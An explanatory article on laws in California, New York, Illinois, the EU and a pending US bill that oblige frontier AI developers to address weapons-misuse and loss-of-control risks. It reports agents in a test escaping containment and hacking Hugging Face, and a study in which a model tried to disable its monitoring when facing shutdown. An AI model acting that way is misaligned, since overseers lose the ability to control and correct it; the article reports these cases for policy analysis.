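# Legal duties on AI developers to prevent CBRN misuse and to keep autonomous systems under human oversight

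## What are these laws meant to prevent, and how did they come about?

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law regulating the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The European Union has begun to enforce its own rules for such models, and a bill is pending in the US House of Representatives. All of these measures address the danger that a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and the danger that a model could do serious harm while no human is in charge of it.

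### The two dangers

In one example of the first danger, a man with an undergraduate degree in biology wants to start an epidemic. He can learn part of what he needs from published papers, but when his laboratory work fails, he has no experienced colleague to ask. An AI model that finds the mistake and suggests what to try next could get him past the point where most amateurs give up.

The man is hypothetical, but developers plan for people like him. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the test that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was using in early 2025 to decide when a model needed stronger safeguards. The test was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use CBRN weapons.

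The quantity at issue is uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a weapon with the model than with a library, a search engine and whatever else they can already use. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift, even if the material is alarming. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for much the same comparison, and they advised policymakers to base their reasoning on it.

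A real example of the second danger occurred in July 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing offline broke out of the test environment, connected to the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The models were running as agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal set by a person but choose the steps themselves, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The test prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI afterwards described the episode as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

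That was a failure of human oversight, which is a person's ability to understand, supervise, correct and stop what an AI system does. Loss of control is the usual term for when a model acts outside the limits its developer or user set and they cannot readily stop it.

The novice with the pathogen has a criminal purpose, and the model helps him. In the Hugging Face case, no human wanted the break-in. Both cases are difficult for existing law because the company that built the model need not have intended any harm.

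### Which models, and which companies

The state laws apply to frontier models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would have to run continuously for about four months to do that many, and very few organisations can pay for this.

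A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. If the developer and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. The developer is distinct from the user, who types the request, and from the deployer. In European law, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital. In the California law, "deploy" means to make the model available to a third party, which the developer often does itself.

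### Why the weapons crimes do not reach the developer

Making a CBRN weapon was a serious crime long before language models existed. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention bind national governments, and Congress passed criminal statutes to implement them in American law. Conviction under any of these statutes depends on what the accused knew or intended.

Section 175 of title 18, as given in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), makes it an offence to "knowingly" develop, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation do so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Under the definition in FindLaw's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, "for use as a weapon" covers any purpose other than protective, research or peaceful ones. Section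 229, which covers chemical weapons, also requires knowledge, both for the person who makes or holds the weapon and for anyone who assists. The nuclear weapons provision, quoted in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 832*, applies to anyone who "willfully participates in or knowingly provides material support" to a terrorist power's programme.

Section 842(p) comes closest to covering what a chatbot might do, because it concerns teaching. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, somebody posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. But instructions are speech, and First Amendment concerns helped to delay a ban across three Congresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The ban created two offences. The first is distributing information on making or using a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of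 violence. The second doesn't require that intent, but the person must know that the particular recipient intends to use the information for such a crime. Each offence carries up to 20 years in prison. The law applies to "any person", which includes companies.

The man with the biology degree is plainly guilty, at the latest once he acquires the agent. The developer does not intend an attack. It also does not know that he plans one, since its servers answer requests from millions of strangers and ordinarily no employee reads the exchange. A company that kept serving him after its own monitoring had exposed his purpose would be much closer to criminal liability. Prosecutors can charge an attempt or a conspiracy, but they cannot compel a developer to test a model before anyone has misused it.

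The agent's case is harder still, because there may be no guilty human. Bommasani and colleagues cite Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student who in 1988 released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of his control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day, and Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Morris had deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff had started a test that was supposed to stay contained. The California law deals with the lack of a human culprit by including, among the conduct it lists, anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

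If the culprit is beyond the law's reach, or there is no culprit, it makes sense to place the duty on whoever can take precautions. The developer decides how to train the model, runs the tests and controls the safeguards, at least until it gives the model away. The Hugging Face attack adds a reason that was less obvious in 2024. OpenAI had not released the model that took part, so no outside deployer or customer could have borne the duty.

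### The veto and the expert report

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics to propose something with a firmer basis. Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting report on June 17, 2025. It supplied the reasoning for the law that followed, though it did not endorse any bill.

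The group was cautious about the evidence. It followed the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in separating harms with clear evidence, such as scams and biased output, from AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control, for which the evidence was "unclear but growing". Some experts expected society-wide harm within months, while others who looked at the same partial evidence thought it was decades away.

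The group also thought the evidence for both risks had grown between its March 2025 draft and the final text. On weapons, it cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. On control, the group cited a test in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time when led to believe that it was being monitored and faced shutdown. Other work suggested that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, which may make reassuring test results less reliable.

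None of this was an attack or an accident. The group itself wrote that the control experiments probably showed no immediate risk, and it warned that exam-style scores can poorly predict how a model behaves in use. Outscoring virologists on test questions does not show that a model can get a novice through months of laboratory work. Much of the evidence also came from the developers' own publications, so outsiders relied largely on what the companies chose to disclose. The evidence on control has since become less hypothetical, because it now involves the servers of a real company, Hugging Face.

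That dependence on the companies is the main argument for transparency. Legislators risk imposing useless rules if they act on thin evidence, and acting too late if they wait for proof. Disclosure produces evidence in the meantime, and it commits the state to rather little if the danger turns out to be small. The group cited tobacco as a warning. The manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they kept it private and paid to create public doubt, and it took decades of litigation to get the documents out. An index of how open the main AI developers were in 2024 gave them an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use.

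The group thought publication alone would not be enough. Tobacco companies had distorted public understanding even after good independent evidence existed, so the group wanted outsiders to check developers' claims, under the motto "trust but verify". Alongside disclosure, it recommended whistleblower protections, independent evaluation and an incident reporting system. It also conceded that disclosure has drawbacks for security and competition.

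Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put much of this into law, though it relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and listed the changes made in response to opponents. Legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

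### The laws in order

The main dates follow, with the position of each measure in early December 2026.

- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047. The bill is dead, though arguments about SB 53 still return to it.
- June 2025: the California expert report appears. It is advice and binds nobody.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which makes large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risk and makes all frontier developers report serious incidents. It has been in force since January 2026. It did not cover the Hugging Face attack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.
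- December 2025: New York's governor signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. An amendment of March 2026 brought it close to the California text, with the same revenue threshold and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Enforcement starts in January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, which restores the idea that California had dropped, a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and the published risk frameworks are not due until January 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.
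- July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bill for a single national framework. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on the day of introduction, July 23. In November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would leave stricter state laws standing, but Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text by November 26.
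- August 2026: the European Commission gains the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models, the European term for foundation models. Those powers are in force. Under the EU rules developers give their safety plans to a government agency in private, whereas California requires a less detailed version in public, a contrast that Senator Scott Wiener's office drew in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

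There is still no federal statute. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, as the Associated Press notes in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on January 3, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

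## Must developers prevent weapons misuse, or only say how they handle the risk?

In the United States, developers mostly have to say how they handle the risk and then do what they said. None of the three state laws requires a developer to keep its model from helping with a weapon, or to hold back a model that is too dangerous. California's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor signed a stronger law in December 2025, then signed its repeal three months later. The European Union does require developers to reduce the risk, but gives them a large say in how much.

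Under each of these measures, someone must decide how much precaution is enough, and the measures differ most in who decides. The table lists them from the strongest duty to the weakest.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Who decides what is enough |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "take reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, be able to shut the model down, and not release it if the risk is unreasonable | A court |
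| RAISE Act as first passed (repealed) | "implement appropriate safeguards" and "not deploy" a model that creates an unreasonable risk | A court |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | "assess and mitigate" systemic risks | The developer, then the European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | publish a framework and comply with it; the largest developers must also submit to an outside judgement of benefits against risks | A licensed outside body, under federal rules |
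| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | publish a framework, comply with it, and make no false statements | The developer |

### The two duties that did not survive

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to Governor Newsom, would have required a developer, before training a model, to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and misuse, and "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a CBRN attack with mass casualties, and "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards". If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

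Under the shutdown requirement, the developer had to be able to stop the training, the model and any modified copies under its control. Its protocol had to describe when it would do so, but none of its duties required a shutdown after any specific event. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) assured open-source programmers that their models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

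"Reasonable care" comes from the law of negligence and means, roughly, the precautions that a sensible company would take given the danger and the cost of avoiding it. The June 2024 draft that the committee analysed set a stricter standard based on the result, requiring the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably risky model. Reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct, so a developer that tested thoroughly but missed a route to a weapon that nobody could have expected might well have shown it.

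The final bill listed what a court should consider in deciding whether a developer had been careful enough:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- whether it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

No item was conclusive. The comparison with rivals is important because under it a weak protocol would have counted against the company that wrote it.

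The first, shorter version of New York's RAISE Act stated outright that a large developer "shall not deploy" a frontier model if doing so would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a CBRN weapon or by crimes that a model commits on its own. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model as well as release to others, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

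The ban did not mention care, so a careful developer could still have broken it. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) classifies the provision as "strict liability", which means liability without fault. That label probably overstates it, because whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what the developer could have done about it, which overlaps heavily with whether the developer took care.

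The ban was also weak against weapons misuse. If a human inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the human's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable design or security measures could have prevented the harm. A developer can foresee that somebody like the man with the biology degree will attempt an attack. But if his chance of success is one in a thousand, his attack is hardly a probable consequence of releasing the model, at least if courts give "probable" its ordinary meaning. The ban would have worked better against a model that commits crimes by itself, because these conditions applied only when a human inflicted the harm.

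In a memorandum attached when she signed this text, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she had already agreed changes with the legislature. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces the whole of the first version with a text close to California's, removing the deployment ban and the duty to implement safeguards.

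Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York also removed the restriction about probable consequences. A risk now counts if the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. New York therefore widened the range of risks that a developer must write about, but dropped the duty to do anything in particular about them. "Due care" survives only in the legislature's findings, which are not binding. The amended act adds one ban: a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs.

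### Europe's duty to mitigate

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They must also test their models adversarially, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Unlike the American state laws, Article 55 imposes a duty to mitigate whether or not the developer has promised anything. It does not specify how far developers must reduce the risk.

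The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for deciding that. Signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show compliance by other adequate means. The Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation.

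The signatory first writes down what level of each risk it would accept, normally as measurable tiers of model capability with a margin for error. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the estimate with its own criteria. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks are acceptable under those criteria. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

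This is the closest measure in force to SB 1047's bar on release. The developer drafts the criteria it later has to meet, but the Commission can challenge them, and the duty in Article 55 still applies if they are loose. California has no equivalent duty that applies regardless of what the developer's document says.

### How a published promise becomes binding

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The amended RAISE Act uses the same verbs, and Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. "Comply with" is what turns a publication rule into something a company can break. With an invented promise, it works like this:

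1. The law obliges the developer to publish a framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before deciding to release.
2. The developer writes, among other things: "We will not release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it helps novices grow dangerous pathogens." No legislature required that sentence.
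3. The developer publishes the framework, and must now comply with it.
4. A rival is about to launch a better model, so the developer releases its own before the laboratory has finished.
5. The state attorney general sues. The case needs little more than the sentence in the framework, the date of release and the date of the laboratory's report.

The attorney general does not have to show that the model was dangerous. If the developer also announced at release that the outside test was complete, that false statement about its compliance is a separate violation, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

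SB 1047 would have allowed a similar case, because it also required the developer to implement its protocol as written. But the state could have fined a developer for breaching its safety duties only if the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The amended RAISE Act has no such condition, so the state can fine a developer for skipping a test even if no harm followed. To enforce SB 1047's broader duties, the state would also have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable or that the developer had not taken enough care, with experts on both sides.

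The problem is in step 2. Suppose the developer's lawyers had changed the sentence to "We take appropriate steps before release, which may include external testing." If the developer then released the same model on the same day with the same test unfinished, the attorney general would have almost no case, though the danger to the public would be the same. A precise promise therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than an evasive one. A developer that wants to be safe and avoid lawsuits has a reason to keep its strict rules in an internal document and publish looser ones, which defeats part of the purpose of a transparency law.

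Before California's legislators voted on SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told them that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and that developers would have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that manages a risk poorly can still comply by disclosing that it does so.

New York's wording is a little tighter than California's. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's framework, as the committee summarised the bill, describes how the developer "approaches" it. One vague paragraph on biological weapons would be easier to challenge in New York, but a developer could still describe a weak procedure in detail.

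SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by requiring protocols to state their requirements "in an objective manner and with sufficient detail and specificity" for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. An earlier print of the RAISE bill on the New York State Senate's website had a similar clause, but the version that passed did not. Such a clause would stop developers from making promises that nobody can check, without requiring them to promise more. It's hard to see what legitimate interest it would harm, since all these texts let developers redact trade secrets and security details.

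A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval. Under both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Having to justify the change publicly is some deterrent. But the public version can be a month out of date, and neither law makes clear which version binds a developer that releases a model before the new version is published.

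### The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test

The federal bill keeps the published framework and adds a standard for judging it. Under the bill text dated July 22 on Representative Trahan's website, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed, independent verification organization to assess whether their controls achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

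The bill defines that phrase as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh "its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. The definition gives no method for comparing deaths with benefits. Regulators usually make this comparison with the value of a statistical life, a dollar figure derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. US agencies set their own figures, and the Department of Transportation's is $13.7 million for 2024.

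In an example with invented figures, a model brings $1 billion of benefit a year and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people.

- Cost of the attack if it happens: 10,000 × $13.7 million = $137 billion.
- Expected cost per year: $137 billion ÷ 1,000 = $137 million.
- Benefit per year: $1 billion.

The model passes easily, since its benefits are about seven times the expected cost. If the true chance is 1 in 100, however, the expected cost becomes $1.37 billion and the model fails. The break-even chance is $1 billion ÷ $137 billion, or about 1 in 137 per year. The value placed on a life affects the result much less. At $10 million per life, the break-even chance only moves to 1 in 100.

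So the assessor has to know whether the yearly probability is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and nobody can measure that. Ten years without an attack would hardly help settle the question, because the chance of such a decade is about 99% if the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000 and still about 90% if it is 1 in 100.

The alternative is to estimate the number from its parts, such as how many people will attempt an attack, what share of them will use this model, and how much the model raises their chance of success. Suppose an assessor starts from 1 in 1,000 and each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as about 1 in 27,000 or as high as about 1 in 37. The break-even point is inside that range, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

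The test would still be useful in clear cases, where a model passes or fails across the whole plausible range. It would also force assessors to state their assumptions, which others could then criticise. But large benefits can outweigh almost any risk. If the model in the illustration brought $50 billion a year instead of $1 billion, it would pass even with a yearly chance of mass death above one in three. Presumably no assessor would certify such a model, but they would need a reason other than the arithmetic to refuse.

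There is a further problem, which I think matters more than the measurement one in practice.

The FRONTIER Act's definition compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, whereas SB 1047's reasonable care standard applies to each precaution separately. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk in the original illustration. It would avert about $68 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that refused to install it would look careless under SB 1047. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the model's benefits outweigh its risk even without the safeguard, so the developer could argue that its existing mitigation is acceptable.

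Failing the test would not in itself bring a fine. The bill would penalize very large developers for failures such as not hiring an assessor, denying it access or not responding to its report. If the assessor recommends corrections, the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. However, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including one that the developer only uses internally, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

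### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure also suits an immature science. A legislature can't sensibly set a maximum probability of an attack if nobody can measure it, and a testing method written into law this year might be obsolete the next. Developers can revise their own frameworks as they learn.

Newsom made a similar argument in his veto message. He wrote that adaptability was critical for a technology "still in its infancy". He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

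Newsom's objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models can't explain the choice of disclosure over prevention, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The vetoed bill was also more adaptable in one respect. It directed a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027, while under SB 53 the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

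Immature science is a good argument against fixed technical limits. It is a weaker argument against a duty of reasonable care, because what counts as reasonable changes with what developers know and what their competitors do. Hochul raises a better objection to that duty, which is that a developer can't tell in advance what the law requires. A company would learn whether it had been careful enough only when a court ruled, perhaps years later. Disclosure rules avoid this problem by having developers write the specifics themselves, but those specifics may be weak.

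Industry groups objected to New York's original ban on other grounds. The AI Alliance Association argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of their products and might stop offering advanced models in the state, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The text gave the argument about foreseeability little support, since the ban covered only unreasonable risks and excluded human misuse that was not reasonably foreseeable. The group had a stronger point about open-weight models, whose developers lose control of the safeguards once anyone can download and alter the model.

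The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the fullest case against relying on disclosure, in a November 2025 paper on why SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. The group argues that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. It says a company could in effect announce that it does nothing because it considers the risks unimportant, and could drop any commitment by publishing an updated policy. The group also quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

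SB 53 requires a framework to address mitigation, so, as the law's defenders can point out, a company that promised to act on a dangerous finding must act. But the group's objection still holds for any company that promised nothing. Defenders can also answer that an empty framework would be embarrassing, and that the major developers were publishing frameworks before any law required it. New York's legislature acknowledged this voluntary publication in its findings, but added that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. Embarrassment also works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and legislators should worry more about the companies that don't.

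A better reply is that disclosure laws leave other law in place. The duties in the amended RAISE Act add to those under any other law, so victims of an attack could still sue a developer for negligence, and they might use its published framework to show what it knew and what it could have done. But a lawsuit would come after the attack, and few companies could pay damages on the scale of the $137 billion in the illustration. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to guard against a harm many times larger. This is the usual economic argument for regulating a danger in advance instead of relying on lawsuits.

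The California committee that reviewed SB 1047 thought a duty to prevent misuse would add only a modest burden. The bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow, and the committee called them "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. It also quoted an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Developers who already do what they claim would face little extra burden from a legal duty beyond the risk of litigation. Those who don't are unlikely to change their practices just because they must publish a description of their own choosing.

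Much therefore depends on what developers choose to write in their frameworks. The frameworks are public, and developers must publish a justification for every material change, so outsiders can compare successive versions and see whether the promises a prosecutor could enforce are becoming more or less precise.

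## What counts as helping someone make a weapon?

In California, New York and Illinois, a model's help counts only if it is "expert-level", concerns a CBRN weapon, and could foreseeably contribute to a disaster that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. These limits come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what a developer's framework must address, so a developer can leave out any danger outside the definition and still comply.

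The three states share one definition. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, found the California and New York versions identical. Illinois closely tracks both, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before the governor signed it has the same wording. In California's version, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a risk is catastrophic if it meets these conditions:

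- It must be "foreseeable and material".
- It must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.
- That activity must "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm must be death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
- The harm must come from a "single incident" in which the model does one of three things.

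The first of the three is "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon. The other two concern models that act without human oversight or evade control.

### The risk and the model's part in it

Because the definition is about risk, it can apply before anyone has been hurt. "Foreseeable" excludes dangers that no sensible developer could have anticipated. After several years of published research on AI and biology, few developers could claim not to have foreseen weapons misuse in general, though they might not have foreseen a particular route to a weapon.

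"Material" is harder to define, since none of the three laws sets a minimum probability. In securities law, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Courts don't have to apply that test here, but if they did, a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths could well be material.

The broad list of developer activities includes "storage," which covers a model that thieves could copy from the developer's servers, and "use," which covers a model that only the company's own staff run.

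"Materially contribute" requires a weaker link than "cause". Suppose the man with the biology degree has a 2% chance of success on his own and a 3% chance with the model. If he succeeds, there is a one in three chance that the model made the difference, because two of every three successes would have happened anyway. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that the harm probably would not have happened otherwise, and one in three is not enough. The claimant could meet that test only if the model more than doubled the man's chances. A court could still decide that raising the chance of an epidemic by half is a material contribution.

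The first version of the RAISE Act, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by the developer's use, storage or release of a model. "Enabled" suggests that the attacker could not have caused the harm without the help, so it probably covers fewer cases than "contribute". Gluck describes the current wording as a broad standard.

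### How much harm, and in how many incidents

The threshold may be easier to reach than it looks for an epidemic, but harder for anything else. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, a total of 22 casualties and well short of the required 51. In 1995 a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital, most with mild symptoms. Whether such an attack passes the threshold depends on how many of the injuries are "serious", a word the laws' definitions do not explain.

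An attack with fewer victims can still qualify through property damage. Property includes intangibles such as data, but a fall in a company's share price does not count in California or New York. The cost of making a contaminated building usable again would presumably count. Wages lost in quarantine probably would not, since they are not damage to property.

The words "single incident" mean that victims of separate attacks are not counted together. If five people, unknown to each other, get the same help from the same model and each poisons 30 victims, the total is 150, but no single attack reaches 51. New York's repealed text set a higher threshold, 100 or more people, but did not require a single incident, so the five attacks might have met it together. One release that starts an epidemic is presumably one incident, however far the disease spreads.

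### What "expert-level assistance" covers

None of the three laws defines "expert-level". The phrase could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help that makes the user as capable as an expert. The first reading fits the grammar better, because the adjective describes the assistance. It also fits the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's explanation, in *SB 53* (2025), that each behaviour on the list used to require expert-level knowledge.

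That still doesn't settle which kind of expert is meant. A laboratory technician who has performed a procedure a hundred times may be more useful to a novice than a professor who has only written about it. Gluck calls the phrase "a relatively high standard", but some summaries omit it. The law firm Goodwin (2025), for example, describes the clause as covering a model "aiding in the creation or release" of a weapon, which would include far more than the statute does.

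New York could settle the meaning of "expert-level" by regulation, because its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act. California gives its agencies no comparable power, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to which models and developers the law covers. Until a regulator or court decides, developers will apply their own reading when they write their frameworks.

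"Creation or release" covers making a weapon and dispersing it. The phrase fits chemical and biological weapons better than nuclear weapons, which are detonated. New York's first text avoided this problem by using "creation or use". The current wording also does not expressly cover help with stealing a finished weapon, because theft is neither creation nor release. A court might still treat the theft as a step towards release.

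The weapons clause covers only CBRN weapons, so it excludes some very dangerous help. The Oklahoma City bomb killed 168 people, but it was a conventional explosive, so a model that designed a similar one would not be giving CBRN assistance. The clause also doesn't cover a hacker who uses a model to shut down hospitals. The state definition includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and in this case the hacker is directing it.

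### The three exclusions

The first exclusion puts the idea of uplift into the statute by excluding information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. According to the California committee, legislators added it in response to opponents.

It matters whether one compares each fact or the whole answer with what a person could find elsewhere. A developer would prefer to compare fact by fact, because almost any single fact in a weapons plan might be in print somewhere. The word "form" points towards comparing the whole answer. The committee drew a similar distinction when it wrote that a search engine might direct someone to information about dangerous pathogens, but a frontier model can synthesize the information and guide the user through making one.

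Because of the words "other than a foundation model", a developer cannot defend its chatbot by pointing out that a rival's would have given the same answer. Without them, each careless release would lower the standard for every other developer. A developer might still be able to point to a website where somebody has posted a chatbot's answer, because the immediate source is then a web page, even though a foundation model wrote the text.

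The second exclusion is for "lawful activity of the federal government", such as a national laboratory using a model in nuclear weapons work or a military laboratory using one to study defences against a pathogen. A secret biological weapons programme would not qualify because it would be unlawful. The exclusion does not cover state agencies, foreign governments or private companies working on their own behalf. It also does not cover the risk from a criminal who steals a model from a federal laboratory.

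The third exclusion covers harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. It is strictly redundant, because a risk counts only if it involves a material contribution, but it reassures developers whose models play a small part in a larger system. The committee describes how researchers in 2022 altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. If a criminal did the same and asked a chatbot only to format the results, the exclusion would protect the chatbot's developer, but it probably would not if the chatbot explained which results were promising and how to act on them.

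### How other texts describe the same danger

The texts differ in how they measure the harm, the model's role and the help it gives.

| Text | Harm required | Model's role | Help covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in force or enacted | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in a single incident | "materially contribute" | "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| First RAISE Act (repealed) | 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion | "caused or materially enabled" | Any, if the harm comes through the creation or use of a CBRN weapon |
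| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Same as the state laws | "materially contribute" | Assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number | "enabling" | Help towards CBRN attacks or accidents |

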